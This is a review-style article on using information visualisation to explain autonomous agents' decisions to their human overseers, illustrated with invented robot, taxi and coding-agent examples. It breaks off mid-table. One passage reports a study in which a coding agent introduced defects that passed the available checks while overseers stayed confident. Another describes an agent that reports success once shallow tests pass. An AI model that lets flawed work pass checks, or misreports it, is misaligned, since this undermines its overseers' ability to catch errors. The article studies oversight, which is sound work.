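# Information visualisation for explaining and overseeing the decisions of autonomous agents

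## What agents record and what their overseers must judge

Information visualisation uses interactive, computer-supported pictures of abstract data to help people think. One of its newer uses is to show what an autonomous agent, such as a warehouse robot or a program that writes software, decided and why. Overseers need these pictures. An overseer is anyone who has to judge an agent's behaviour and may accept, correct or stop it. Some overseers look at finished work, while others, called operators, supervise an agent during a live or simulated control task such as managing vehicles.

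The usual definition of information visualisation comes from Card, Mackinlay and Shneiderman's *Readings in Information Visualization* (1999), which describes it as "the use of computer-supported, interactive, visual representations of abstract data to amplify cognition". Liu, Nersessian and Stasko's *Distributed Cognition as a Theoretical Framework for Information Visualization* and Maletic's lecture slides, *Information Visualization*, both use this wording. A shorter version without the word "abstract" also circulates, but Fekete, van Wijk and colleagues point out in *The Value of Information Visualization* that it is really the 1999 book's definition of visualisation in general. The 1999 book also contains the reference model, which describes visualisation as steps from raw data to data tables, visual structures and views.

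Medical scans and maps show data that already has a spatial layout. Abstract data has none, so someone must choose its geometry, as Andrews (2025) notes in *Information Visualisation*. They must decide whether distance across the screen represents time, expected reward or something else, and a poor choice can hide what the viewer needs to see.

The word "amplify" is more contentious. Liu and colleagues follow the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins, who argued that a person who writes something down and reads it later is using different skills, writing and reading, rather than a stronger memory. Any gain in memory belongs to the person and the paper together. If that is right, an overseer who judges an agent well with a display may judge it no better than before once the display is gone, so an experiment has to specify whether it tests judgement with the display or after its removal.

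### A robot and a coding agent

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person directing each one. *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2018), a survey of ways to help people trust such systems appropriately, defines them broadly enough to include both a simple assembly-line robot and HAL 9000, the fictional computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It also treats autonomy as something a user delegates. The user remains a supervisor and mostly needs to know whether the agent can do the task within the user's goals and constraints, which is a narrower question than how the agent works internally.

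Take an invented robot that has to bring a parcel to a packing desk. It earns 10 points for the delivery and loses 1 point for every move. At a junction it has three options. The left aisle leads to the desk in 4 moves. The right aisle takes 2 moves if it is clear, but 10 if a pallet blocks it and the robot has to turn back. The robot could also visit its charger first, which makes 9 moves in all. The rule by which an agent picks an action in each situation is its policy. The Q-value of an action is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes that action now and then follows its policy:

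Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …]

Here s is the situation, a is the action taken first, each r is the reward from one later step, and E is the average over everything that might happen. This example leaves out the discount factor that many systems use to shrink distant rewards. The left aisle is worth 10 − 4 = 6. If the robot estimates a 30% chance of a blockage, the right aisle is worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 0 = 5.6. Charging first is worth 1. A policy that chooses the action with the highest Q-value sends the robot left.

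Someone watching from the end of the aisle sees the robot skip the shorter route and may well think it is malfunctioning. If the estimate had been 20% instead of 30%, the right aisle would have been worth 6.4 and the robot would have gone right.

The second agent writes code. A company asks it to repair a function that calculates when invoices fall due. It reads some files, writes a plan, edits the function, runs the tests and reports that they pass. Its policy is a language model together with its instructions and tools. The model produces the next action from the text of the work so far. An agent like this does not usually compute Q-values, so there may be no score for the repairs it did not choose.

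Both agents can leave an execution trace, the time-ordered record of an agent's steps, including its actions, their results and any stated reasons. The robot's trace might contain positions, sensor readings and the Q-values at each junction, if its designers chose to store them. The coding agent's trace is mostly text: commands, file contents, error messages and the model's own commentary. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) uses "trace" for the material an interface shows the user, which can include planned steps, summaries, citations and screenshots.

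### Why decision data are abstract and logs are hard to read

A line on a floor plan shows the robot's route exactly, but not the 5.6, the 30%, or the rule that deducts one point for each move, which together determined its decision. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen held that an explanation answers a why-question that compares possibilities. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) applies this to agents, whose overseers want to know why they chose one option and not the others. The route does not show the rejected options. These options, the expected rewards and the priorities behind them have no natural shape or location, so the decision data are abstract even when the agent is a physical robot moving about a building.

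A log may contain all the numbers and still be hard to read, partly because people work through text and numbers one item at a time, with conscious effort. They pick up some visual features, such as colour, quickly and all at once. Andrews demonstrates this with a block of digits in which the reader has to count the 3s. The task is slow when all the digits are black and nearly immediate when the 3s are red.

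Tables work well for looking up single values, but plots are better for seeing patterns. Fekete and colleagues give the example of a spreadsheet listing college education and income for the American states. A reader can find the state with the highest income in a few seconds. It is hard to see from the spreadsheet whether education and income are correlated, or that Nevada and Utah depart from the pattern, but both are easy to see in a scatterplot. Similarly, an overseer can look up the robot's Q-value for the left aisle at step 212 in its log, but would have to compare hundreds of lines to see whether the robot began to avoid the right aisle after its second blockage.

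An agent's record can also be too long. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched twelve employees of a technology firm use an agent that operates a web browser, and many of them found its reasoning text, plans and screenshots wordy and repetitive. But a summary of the general process can leave out the one step that went wrong. The right record also depends on who will read it. The first explanations that agents produced were raw reasoning traces, which Rosenfeld and Richardson think suit debugging better than other uses because readers need to understand the technical detail.

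It is risky for an overseer to judge the coding agent by its result alone, without looking at the record. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that carry out scientific research, describes an experiment by Wang and Wang in which a coding agent received human feedback on its visible output alone and never fully completed a task. Many internal faults can produce the same visible output, so the people giving feedback could not locate the cause.

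Developers often take shortcuts anyway. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual parts. If the invoice tests use only dates in the middle of the month, the repaired function could put "one month after 31 January" in March and still pass every test. This error would be no easier to notice in a chart of the passed tests, or in a display with poor fidelity, meaning one whose contents do not match what produced the agent's behaviour.

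### What studies measure

Researchers who test displays for overseers measure several different things, and the word "understanding" can cover most of them.

| Outcome | How a study can measure it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding facts in a record | Questions with a known answer, scored for correctness and time | How often did the robot enter the right aisle? |
| Accurate mental model: a correct working idea of what the agent is trying to do and how it chooses | Descriptions in the person's own words, or rankings of the agent's priorities | Does the robot's policy favour a short route or a certain one? |
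| Predicting the next action | A new situation, with the agent's real choice as the answer | Which way will it turn at this junction? |
| Detecting errors | The share of known errors that people find | Does anyone notice the March due date? |
| Appropriate reliance: accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong | Decisions to accept or reject, compared with the truth | Does the developer send the faulty repair back? |
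| Confidence | A rating of how sure the person is of a judgement | "I am certain this code works" |
| Trust | A questionnaire on willingness to depend on the agent | "I would let it handle invoices" |
| Workload | A rating of mental effort, sometimes with bodily measures | "Checking this was tiring" |

Finding facts is the easiest of these to score. Fekete and colleagues note that researchers can repeat search trials with many people and average the results, while insight has no predefined correct answer. But a person can count the robot's visits to the right aisle perfectly and still wrongly believe that a wiring fault keeps it out.

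Prediction demands more, but it too can succeed for the wrong reason. A developer who has learned that the coding agent reports success whenever the tests pass can predict its next message every time without suspecting that the due date is wrong. To detect an error, the overseer needs a standard from outside the agent, in this case knowledge of how the company wants its invoices dated. Even a perfect account of the agent's choices does not supply that. An overseer who does find an error may still rely on the work because fixing it would cost too much.

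Overseers can feel confident and still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects that passed the available checks. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident. The paper therefore distinguishes how attentive people feel, what checking they visibly do, and whether that checking could reveal a problem. A redesigned interface tested by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues helped people find errors faster and raised their confidence, without a meaningful gain in final accuracy. However, the test had twelve participants and could easily have missed a modest gain.

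Trust needs the most care because a rise in it is easy to mistake for an improvement. Israelsen and Ahmed define trust as a psychological state in which one party willingly depends on another, and distinguish it from behaviour such as accepting the agent's plan or switching the agent off. They cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's performance tended to raise people's reported trust without a corresponding change in their behaviour. Even when behaviour does change, people who trust an unreliable agent more will accept more of its mistakes. A low workload rating is also ambiguous, because the display may have made checking easier or the person may have stopped checking.

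### One hundred runs

Accuracy, the percentage of correct decisions, is not enough to measure appropriate reliance, because two overseers with the same accuracy can catch different numbers of errors. In an invented example, an agent completes 100 runs and gets 20 of them wrong. One overseer rejects 8 of the 20 wrong runs, catching 40% of the errors, but also rejects 8 of the 80 right ones. The overseer's correct decisions are the 8 justified rejections and the 72 justified acceptances, so accuracy is 80%. An overseer who accepted everything without looking would also score 80% but would catch no errors.

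Accuracy here is 80, plus the number of wrong runs rejected, minus the number of right runs rejected. An overseer who rejects as many right runs as wrong ones therefore scores 80.

| Overseer | Wrong runs rejected | Right runs rejected | Accuracy | Errors left in accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 80% | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| The overseer above | 8 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 80% | 12 of 84 (14%) |
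| A stricter overseer | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 80% | 4 of 68 (6%) |

Which of the three does best depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a needless rejection is as harmful as a missed error, and the overseer's time is not counted, all three do equally well. If a missed error is ten times as harmful, the totals are 200 for accepting everything, 128 for the overseer in the example and 56 for the stricter one. A study that reports only accuracy would find no difference between displays that produced these three patterns.

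A log that records only decisions is worse still. It would show 84 acceptances and 16 rejections, the same totals as for an overseer who rejected 16 runs at random. The random overseer would on average catch about 3 errors and reject about 13 good runs, for an accuracy of roughly 70%, but nobody could tell the two overseers apart without knowing which runs were wrong. *Autonomous Research Agents* makes this objection to review stages that record only whether a person accepted or rejected an agent's work. The survey also cites an experiment by He and colleagues in which an exercise meant to expose a model's weaknesses made people rely on the model less overall, but not more selectively. Someone who counted only rejections could mistake such a result for better oversight.

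The score also depends on the proportion of wrong runs, which researchers usually choose in an experiment. Suppose the overseer still rejects 40% of wrong runs and 10% of right ones, but the agent now fails in only 5 of 100 runs. The overseer's expected accuracy is 87.5%, while accepting every run would give 95%. If the agent fails in 50 runs, the overseer's expected accuracy is 65%, while accepting every run would give 50%. The overseer is equally good at telling right from wrong in both cases, so a comparison between studies has to start from the two rejection rates and the agent's error rate.

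## Theory: the Card, Mackinlay and Shneiderman model applied to an agent's decision

A chart of an agent's record is the result of several choices. Someone selected part of the record, arranged it in a table, turned the table into marks and fitted the marks on a screen. Card, Mackinlay and Shneiderman's reference model orders these choices as three transformations from raw data to a view. If a fact is missing from the screen, the model helps identify the step where it disappeared.

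The publisher of Card and colleagues' 1999 book recommends it to people in financial analysis, statistics and information design, to managers of scientific data, and to professionals in fields such as medicine and bioinformatics. The book was not about overseeing agents, so its model may not work when applied to the decisions of a robot or a taxi.

### From raw data to a view

Raw data are whatever a system records, in any format. Data transformations turn them into data tables of cases and variables. In a table of taxi trips, each trip is a case and its length is a variable. The table also needs a description of its variables, because a program has to treat different kinds differently. Names such as "north" and "south" have no order, ranks have an order but no fixed distances between them, and quantities allow arithmetic.

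Visual mappings turn the table into a visual structure, which consists of a space (usually with axes), the marks placed in it (points, lines, areas or volumes), and their properties, such as colour and size. View transformations then determine which part of the structure appears on the screen, at what scale and from what viewpoint.

At the end of the chain the model has a person with a task, who can go back and change any of the transformations.

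| Transformation | From and to | What the user can control |
|---|---|---|
| Data transformation | Raw data to data table | Which records to include, how to group them, what to calculate from them |
| Visual mapping | Data table to visual structure | Which variable sets position, length, colour or shape |
| View transformation | Visual structure to view | Zoom, scrolling, viewpoint, which region to magnify |

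Many displays let the user zoom but fix everything else. An article in ACM Queue describes Tableau, a program that also lets users change the visual mapping. Analysts drag variables onto "shelves" for position, size, shape and colour, and the program translates the arrangement into a chart and the database queries behind it. They don't have to write code, but they need to understand how the program generates charts. An operator with seconds to approve a manoeuvre probably cannot choose the mapping this way, so the display's designer makes most of the choices in advance.

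People sometimes confuse the reference model with the data state model, which Ed Chi set out in his doctoral thesis, also in 1999. Chi's model also has four stages: values, an analytical abstraction, a visualisation abstraction and a view. The main difference is that Chi puts the visual mapping last, while Card, Mackinlay and Shneiderman put it in the middle, so that their last step only adjusts a picture that already has axes and marks. Chi's visualisation abstraction is still data, though in a form that some technique can draw, such as a tree. He also names operations within a single stage, such as shortening a list without changing its type. Chi wanted to compare visualisation techniques by their operations and show programmers which ones they could reuse. The reference model is more convenient for working out what an overseer can see, because it separates the choice of marks from the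 choice of what fits on the screen.

### How pictures help people think

The book lists six ways in which a picture can help. It can hold information that people would otherwise have to remember, as paper does for someone doing a long multiplication. Grouping related items reduces searching, and patterns become easier to detect. People can answer some questions by looking instead of calculating, such as which of two lines is steeper. A picture can also help people monitor many things at once, because movement or a change of colour attracts attention. If the picture is interactive, people can manipulate it and watch what happens.

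All six reduce the effort of finding and combining information already in the data. They can help an overseer look through 3,000 numbers, but they cannot supply a fact that nobody recorded.

### A taxi and its six actions

*Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues) describes a standard test task in which an agent drives a taxi around a grid of 5 by 5 cells, with walls between some of them. The taxi has to collect a passenger from one of four special locations and drop them off at a destination, also one of the four. The agent loses 1 point for each step and earns 20 for completing the trip. It can move in four directions, pick up the passenger or drop them off, which makes six actions. The task has 500 states, because the taxi can be in 25 cells, the passenger in 5 places (the four locations or the taxi itself), and the destination in 4.

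The numbers from here on are invented. The taxi is two cells north of its passenger. It needs two moves south, a pick-up, four moves to the destination and a drop-off. That makes 8 steps, so going south is worth 20 − 8 = 12. Any other direction wastes one move going away and another coming back, and should be worth 10. Suppose that trying to pick up or drop off in the wrong place costs 10 points on top of the usual 1 and leaves the taxi where it was. Each of these actions is then worth 12 − 11 = 1. The agent has learned its Q-values from experience, and some of them are slightly off:

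| Action | Q-value |
|---|---|
| South | 12.0 |
| North | 10.2 |
| East | 10.1 |
| West | 9.7 |
| Pick up | 1 |
| Drop off | 1 |

The raw data might be a file of 3,000 such Q-values, six for each state, and a log with one line for each step of each trip. These data already leave out much, including which rewards the agent expects. Eight steps and a delivery worth 20 produce a value of 12.0, but so would three steps and a delivery worth 15. An overseer who suspects that the agent expects the wrong fare needs the separate rewards and cannot recover them from the total.

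### Choosing the table

The designer of a display has to decide what counts as a case. Each row could be a state, with its six Q-values in six columns, or one step of one trip, with columns for the time, the state and the action taken.

Suppose a badly trained taxi shuttles between two cells before it fetches the passenger. In the table of steps, the same two states alternate, and a plot of position against time shows a zigzag. The table of states has only one row for each state, however often the taxi enters it, so it does not show the shuttling unless the designer adds a count of visits. But the table of steps omits states that never came up during the recorded trips, and these may be the ones that worry the overseer most.

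Data transformations can also calculate new columns. An overseer cannot study 500 states one by one and needs some way of choosing among them. Criticality is a number that indicates how much depends on the choice of action in a state, and PolicyExplainer, an interface that Mishra and colleagues built for questioning a learned policy, uses it to sort states. It is the highest Q-value minus the mean of all of them:

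C(s) = max Q(s, a) − (1/N) Σ Q(s, a)

Here N is the number of actions, and the maximum and sum run over all of them. The criticality is the expected loss of reward if the agent takes one random action and then returns to its policy. For the taxi north of its passenger, the mean is 44 ÷ 6 = 7.33 and the criticality is 12.0 − 7.33 = 4.67.

In a milder version of the task, a wrong action loses at most half a point. The Q-values in one of its states are 12.0, 11.9, 11.8, 11.7, 11.6 and 11.5, so the mean is 11.75 and the criticality is only 0.25. If the overseer has time to check only one of these two states, it makes sense to choose the one with a criticality of 4.67.

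Replacing six numbers with one loses information, however. Two more invented states show how much:

| State | Q-values | Best minus second best | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger to the south | 12.0, 10.2, 10.1, 9.7, 1, 1 | 1.8 | 4.67 |
| Three good routes | 12.0, 11.9, 11.9, 6.2, 1, 1 | 0.1 | 4.67 |
| Little at stake | 12.0, 11.9, 11.8, 11.7, 11.6, 11.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Stuck taxi | −50.0, −50.1, −50.2, −50.3, −50.4, −50.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

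With three good routes, the agent values its best actions almost equally, so a tiny error in its estimates would change what it does. Criticality does not show this, because it compares the best action with the average of all six actions, not with the second-best. The two useless actions, picking up and dropping off, have a large effect on that average. Without them, the state with the passenger to the south has a mean of 10.5 and a criticality of 1.5.

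The stuck taxi is about to lose 50 points whatever it does, but its criticality is as low as that of the taxi with little at stake, because subtracting the mean removes any information about whether the agent's prospects are good or bad. Doubling every reward also doubles every criticality without changing the policy, so an overseer cannot use the raw scores to compare two agents with different reward scales.

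Anscombe's quartet, which Andrews includes in his course notes, is a well-known statistical demonstration of the same problem. Its four small datasets have nearly identical means, variances and correlations but look completely different when plotted. An overseer can reasonably use a summary to choose which states to open, provided that they can still see the numbers it came from.

### Choosing the marks

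Mackinlay's 1986 paper *Automating the Design of Graphical Presentations of Relational Information* proposed judging a visual mapping by its expressiveness and effectiveness. A picture is expressive if it encodes all the facts in the chosen data and only those facts. Of two pictures that encode the same facts, the more effective one is quicker to interpret or leads to fewer errors.

A chart can easily break the "only" part of expressiveness by accident. A log may number the taxi's actions from 0 to 5. If a program plots these numbers as quantities on a line chart, east appears to lie between north and west, and the line climbs when the taxi goes from driving to dropping off, although the data contain no such order or increase. Bars cause a similar problem if their axis does not start at zero. In the state with little at stake, an axis starting at 11.4 makes the bar for 12.0 six times as long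 as the bar for 11.5, although the value is only about 4% higher.

For effectiveness, designers often turn to a ranking by the statisticians William Cleveland and Robert McGill. In 1984 they ordered the judgements people make when they read quantities from a graph, starting with the most accurate:

1. Position along a common scale
2. Position along identical scales that are not aligned
3. Length, direction and angle
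4. Area
5. Volume and curvature
6. Shading and colour saturation

They tested part of this order by asking people what percentage one marked value was of another. Errors were larger for lengths than for positions, and roughly twice as large for angles as for positions. The lower ranks relied more on theory and earlier research. Mackinlay extended the ranking to names and ranks, for which the order changes. Hue, for example, is second only to position for telling names apart but ranks low for quantities, so it suits the taxi's action better than its Q-value.

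The taxi's six Q-values when the passenger is to the south could be drawn as dots, bars or shades of blue. On a common 12-centimetre scale from 0 to 12, the dot for south is 1.8 centimetres ahead of the dot for north. Bars starting at zero end at the same positions, so they work about as well. If five shades of blue each cover an equal part of the range, the darkest covers 9.6 to 12.0, which includes the values for all four directions. The overseer then sees four equally good moves and two bad ones, and cannot see why the taxi should go south. Volume is also low in the ranking, which counts against drawing Q-values as solid blocks in simulated depth.

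The scale matters as much as the mark. A program might stretch each state's values to fill the available width, with the lowest at the left edge and the highest at the right. With the passenger to the south, the gap between the two best actions fills 16% of the width (1.8 out of 11). In the state with little at stake, the gap fills 20% (0.1 out of 0.5). An overseer who compared the two pictures without reading the axes would wrongly conclude that the agent had a clearer preference in the second state.

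The ranking has a limited scope because Cleveland and McGill's participants compared two values, while an overseer may want to know whether anything looks odd among 500 states. Shading makes a single Q-value hard to read, but it can show the whole policy in a small space, where a cluster of unexpectedly pale cells may be visible at a glance. Three thousand dots on accurate scales would fill many screens. Which mark is more effective depends on whether the overseer is reading a value or looking for states to investigate.

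### Overview, filter and details

In *The Eyes Have It* (1996), Shneiderman advised designers to combine the two kinds of looking in sequence: "overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". He had arrived at this guideline repeatedly in his own projects, not through an experiment. In *Lecture 4*, Munzner (2006) teaches the paper together with the opening chapter of the 1999 book.

The taxi's policy fits the sequence well. Twenty small maps of the grid, one for each combination of passenger place and destination, can show all 500 states on one screen, with 25 cells per map. Darker cells have higher criticality. The overseer notices a dark patch on one map, zooms in and filters out every state with a criticality below 1. Clicking on a remaining cell shows its six Q-values as dots on a common scale. In the reference model, zooming is a view transformation, while filtering changes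 which rows of the table are drawn.

This overview can show only the variable its designer chose. Suppose the taxi drives north in one cell but south in all the neighbouring cells in the same situation. If the criticality in that cell is ordinary, its shade is too, and the overseer has no reason to click on it. If hue shows the chosen action instead, the cell stands out, but the overseer can no longer tell where the choice matters most. Two sets of maps side by side would show both variables, but each set would be half the size.

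The filter causes a more serious loss because nothing on the screen shows it. A threshold of 1 removes the state with little at stake, as intended, but also the stuck taxi. An overseer looking for situations where the agent is in trouble should filter by the highest Q-value, and one looking for fragile decisions should filter by the gap between the two best actions. The gap is more useful for the warehouse robot, whose choice of aisle depended on a small difference in one estimate. Someone who inherits a display with a criticality filter already on might never learn that the stuck taxi exists. Displaying the number of hidden states would at least prompt them to ask what was hidden.

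### Information visualisation as an assurance

Israelsen and Ahmed place information visualisation within a wider account of how people come to trust agents. They call any property or behaviour of an agent that affects a user's trust an assurance. Examples include a reported probability of success, an explanation, and careful driving. Their survey sorts designed assurances into seven classes by how much the agent's core functions depend on them. Aligning the agent's goals with the user's is at one end, because the agent cannot work properly without it. Information visualisation is near the other end, because designers can often add it to a finished system.

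Israelsen and Ahmed call the last class user assessment. Designers display raw readings, or let users watch the agent perform, and leave users to draw their own conclusions. In the reference model's terms, users must do the data transformation in their heads. This comparison extends the model to Israelsen and Ahmed's work, which does not cite the 1999 book.

The running example is an unmanned vehicle that leads a convoy through a network of roads while a pursuer tries to catch it. Sensors along the roads report the pursuer's position only occasionally and sometimes raise false alarms. Raw data are enough for a trained supervisor to conclude that the vehicle's wheels are spinning when the speedometer shows a high reading but the vehicle is standing still. Operators, especially untrained ones, find it much harder to work out how uncertainty in the sensors affects the outcome of the mission,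 and learning this by experience could take too long. Designers therefore have to process the data first to show that relationship.

Israelsen and Ahmed list four assumptions that designers make when they rely on raw displays: users can form a good enough mental model without help, they have similar abilities and experience, no other compelling source of information distracts them, and common biases, such as giving too much weight to recent events, do not interfere. Israelsen and Ahmed consider these assumptions plausible for trained staff in a factory or the military but not for buyers of a consumer product. Processing the data relaxes the first assumption but leaves the others largely in place, because people with different experience can also read the same chart differently.

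The survey also distinguishes between showing users an agent's algorithm and showing them its by-products. If the vehicle chooses its turns with a decision tree, a supervisor can read the tree to find the rule that produced a turn. Charts of sensor readings or expected rewards instead show the algorithm's inputs or outputs. The taxi is an unusually simple case because its policy always picks the highest Q-value, which leaves little else to explain about a single choice. But the table of Q-values does not show how the agent learned them. Israelsen and Ahmed warn that assurances designers add to an agent tend to be weaker than those built into its core functions, because the added ones depend more on how people respond.

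### Readable data and good judgement

The theory helps a designer make data readable, but it does not establish that they are the right data. Suppose that the city closes the road south of the taxi for roadworks after the agent has finished training. The agent still gives south a Q-value of 12.0. The file, the table and the dots all reproduce that number correctly, and the overseer quickly sees that the agent estimates the highest return for going south. The taxi then drives into the roadworks. A better encoding would not have helped, because the closure was not in the raw data.

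Sorting by criticality could make this worse. If a state contains a hazard the agent has never met, the agent may value all six actions there at about 12, so the state will score close to zero and end up at the bottom of the list. The overseer would be least likely to check it, even though a person who knew about the hazard would check it first. Criticality is based on the agent's own estimate of what is at stake, so it cannot reveal a danger the agent has not learned about.

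Mackinlay's expressiveness criterion has the same limitation, because it covers whether a picture matches the data but not whether the data are accurate. The taxi's Q-values for north and west are 10.2 and 9.7, so a chart that ranks north above west is fully expressive. But both moves are really worth 10, and the difference is a learning error. An overseer might invent a reason why the taxi prefers north. To prevent this, the designer would need to add a column to the table for the uncertainty of each estimate, which many agents do not record.

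Accurate Q-values do not always explain what the agent did. Some of the agents that Mishra and colleagues trained occasionally act at random while learning, so that they try more of their options. If a taxi chooses at random among its six actions in 10% of its steps, it will depart from its best action in about 8% of all steps (0.1 × 5/6), or about 50 times in a log of 600 steps. Next to a chart of Q-values, each of these departures looks like a malfunction unless the log also records which moves were random.

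Even with the right data, overseers can read a value correctly and still judge it differently. Two overseers may both read a criticality of 4.67. One takes it to mean that a mistake here would have serious consequences, and checks the route. The other takes it to mean that the agent strongly prefers its choice, and approves the route. Mackinlay's criterion of effectiveness cannot distinguish between them, because both read the number correctly.

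People may also judge a display by features unrelated to its data. Mayr, Hynek and colleagues, in *Trust in Information Visualization*, distinguish between readers who work through the information until they understand its quality and uncertainty, and readers who rely on superficial cues. A tidy layout or an extra decimal place could be such a cue. In Israelsen and Ahmed's physical example, a user may trust a robot less because it has old tyres, or because a large tool on its front makes it look unsafe, and this impression can outweigh a display that the designers meant to be reassuring. A designer can apply Mackinlay's rule that a picture should convey only the facts in the data to the marks, but not to everything else the overseer notices.

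Experiments are needed to test whether a readable display improves judgement. Israelsen and Ahmed reviewed research on making models interpretable, visualising data and explaining decisions, and found that much of it reflected what engineers thought users needed. In the work that did not treat trust formally, they found no experiments that measured whether users' trust changed.

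## Design studies: systems for questioning policies and reading traces

Researchers who design displays for overseers usually build a working system and ask a few people to try it. Building the system shows whether a program can extract the necessary data from an agent, and the trial shows which parts of it people use and where they get stuck.

An early example comes from military simulation, where software pilots fly alongside or against human players. Before an exercise, testers had to check that a pilot behaved correctly, typically by watching it on a map that showed its position, speed and weapons but not its goals. VISTA, a toolkit for displaying the behaviour of simulated agents, also showed the pilot's goals and perceptions. *Explaining Agent Behavior* (Taylor, Knudsen and Holt, 2006) extended VISTA so that users could click on a goal or an enemy aircraft and choose from a list of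 questions, such as why the pilot was not pursuing a different goal. A separate program composed the answers from the pilot's log and from stored knowledge about air combat and the pilot's design. Because it was separate, the program could serve different agents without slowing them down, but it had no direct access to the pilot's decisions and had to reconstruct them.

Twelve people then checked recorded missions against a description of correct behaviour. In one mission the pilot flew correctly, in another it chose the wrong missile, and in a third it began its attack too early. Half of the participants had the full display and half had a reduced one. Taylor and colleagues report, without giving scores, that the first group described the pilot's hidden decisions better, gave more accurate times and distances, and detected errors more consistently. The reduced display also lacked the enemy's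 range and bearing, so some of the advantage may have come from this extra data rather than from the explanations. However, the study did ask people to find faults in an agent's behaviour, which the evaluation of PolicyExplainer, published sixteen years later, did not do.

### PolicyExplainer's panels

Mishra and colleagues designed PolicyExplainer for people without expertise in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. They first consulted three researchers who had explained such agents to non-experts. They drew four requirements from the replies and the literature: an overview of the policy, a picture of each state, a way to question the agent, and some protection against too many explanations at once.

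The interface has eight linked panels. Two bar charts show how often the policy picks each action and how often it earns each reward. A third panel draws every state as a dot, places similar states near each other, and colours each dot by the chosen action. A fourth lists the states in order of criticality, 50 at a time. When the user selects some states, two more panels show them in detail. One draws each state as a line across a row of vertical axes, with one axis per feature. The other shows each available action as a small rectangle shaded by its Q-value, with a border around the action the policy picks. The seventh panel traces the agent's path from a selected state to its goal, and the eighth displays explanations.

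In the panel of Q-values, users click the chosen action to ask "Why?", drag from it to another action to ask "Why not?", and click an action's icon to ask "When?"

### A decision tree fitted to the policy

The answers come from a second model, a decision tree. After the agent has finished training, Mishra and colleagues list its states and the action it picks in each, then train the tree to reproduce the list. Each branching point compares one feature with a threshold, and each end point, or leaf, gives an action. Mishra and colleagues deliberately overfit the tree, which means letting it learn the peculiarities of the examples. This would be a problem if the tree had to predict new cases, but the list already contains the states it has to cover.

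To answer "Why?", the program follows the selected state's path through the tree and collects the conditions along it. Suppose the taxi's grid has rows 0 to 4, counted from the north. If one branching point on the path requires a row of at least 1 and another requires a row below 3, only rows 1 and 2 remain. Combined with the conditions on the other features, this might give the rule "if the taxi is in row 1 or 2 and the passenger is waiting in the south-west corner, drive south". The explanation panel draws the rule as a coloured band running through one box for each relevant feature.

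To answer a "Why not?" question, the program searches for the most similar state in which the policy does pick the alternative action, then shows the rules for both states so that the user can compare them. It measures similarity by the Euclidean distance between the states' features, which can be misleading when a feature's numbers are only labels. If a program codes the passenger's five possible places as 0 to 4, places 0 and 1 count as close together and places 0 and 4 as far apart, wherever they are on the grid. The answer also doesn't show how much worse the alternative would be, so the user has to look that up in the panel of Q-values.

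To answer "When?", the program finds all the leaves for the action and shows the rules for the three that cover the most states. If an action has 12 leaves covering 200 states and the largest three cover 150, the answer omits the other 50, which are the unusual cases. A pie chart with each explanation shows how many states the explanation covers, so a careful user can tell that some are missing.

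The tree picks the same action as the policy in at least 99% of states in each of the three tasks that Mishra and colleagues tried. One task has 10,368 states, so the tree could still be wrong in about 100 of them. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the explanations are highly accurate. They are accurate about which action the agent takes in each state, but the 99% figure does not measure whether they match how the agent chose it. The agent does not use the tree, and a different tree could match its actions equally well while giving different rules. In the task with 10,368 states, the agent learned its Q-values by a method that adds up weighted features, so the thresholds in an explanation played no part in its choices.

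### The robot that carries one box

That task is StackBot, in which a robot on a 4-by-4 grid must bring two boxes to a goal. It can hold both at once. It loses 1 point per step and earns 20 for picking up a box, 350 for dropping one off and 500 for finishing. Mishra and colleagues trained it to be cautious, and it never carries more than one box at a time.

They describe how Gary, an imaginary user who does not know about this training, might find out. Gary plots the robot's path from State 268 and sees it pass the second box while it still has room for another. He then opens State 4950, where the robot drives east although he expects it to pick up the box. The Q-value for picking up is only slightly lower than the one for driving east. He asks why the robot did not pick up the box. According to the answer, it drives east whenever a box is to the left of the goal and it has room for one more.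 He then asks when it picks up boxes and learns that its hands must be empty. Mishra and colleagues conclude that Gary now understands the behaviour.

Gary can now predict the robot's next action from a rule he could not have learned by watching a single delivery, but he still does not know why the robot follows it. Carrying both boxes would save a return trip, which on this grid is at most 12 moves. If each box earns its own reward, two pick-ups, two deliveries and the final bonus add up to 1,240 points, so carrying one box at a time lowers the total by at most about 1%. With so small a difference, a minor error in the learned Q-values could have produced the same habit as a deliberate precaution. An overseer would want to correct an error but might leave a precaution alone. Neither the tree nor the Q-values show which it is, because the reason lies in how the agent was trained.

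The case also shows the value of linking panels. At 50 states per page, the list of critical states is more than 200 pages long, and nothing in it marks State 4950 as odd. Gary finds it by noticing something strange in a path and then looking for the state where it happens.

### Ten students and three HIV researchers

Ten graduate students of computer science compared PolicyExplainer with explanations in text. The text came from an existing technique that lists every condition under which the agent would take an action. Each student used both interfaces on the taxi task, in varying order, and looked at three explanations for each type of question. They told the experimenter when they thought they had understood, and rated each interface afterwards. Mishra and colleagues give the individual ratings in their preprint of 2021, from which the medians follow:

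| Statement, rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) | PolicyExplainer | Text | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanations were easy to understand | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| They helped increase trust in the agent | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| They were easy to process mentally | 7 | 2.5 | 0 |

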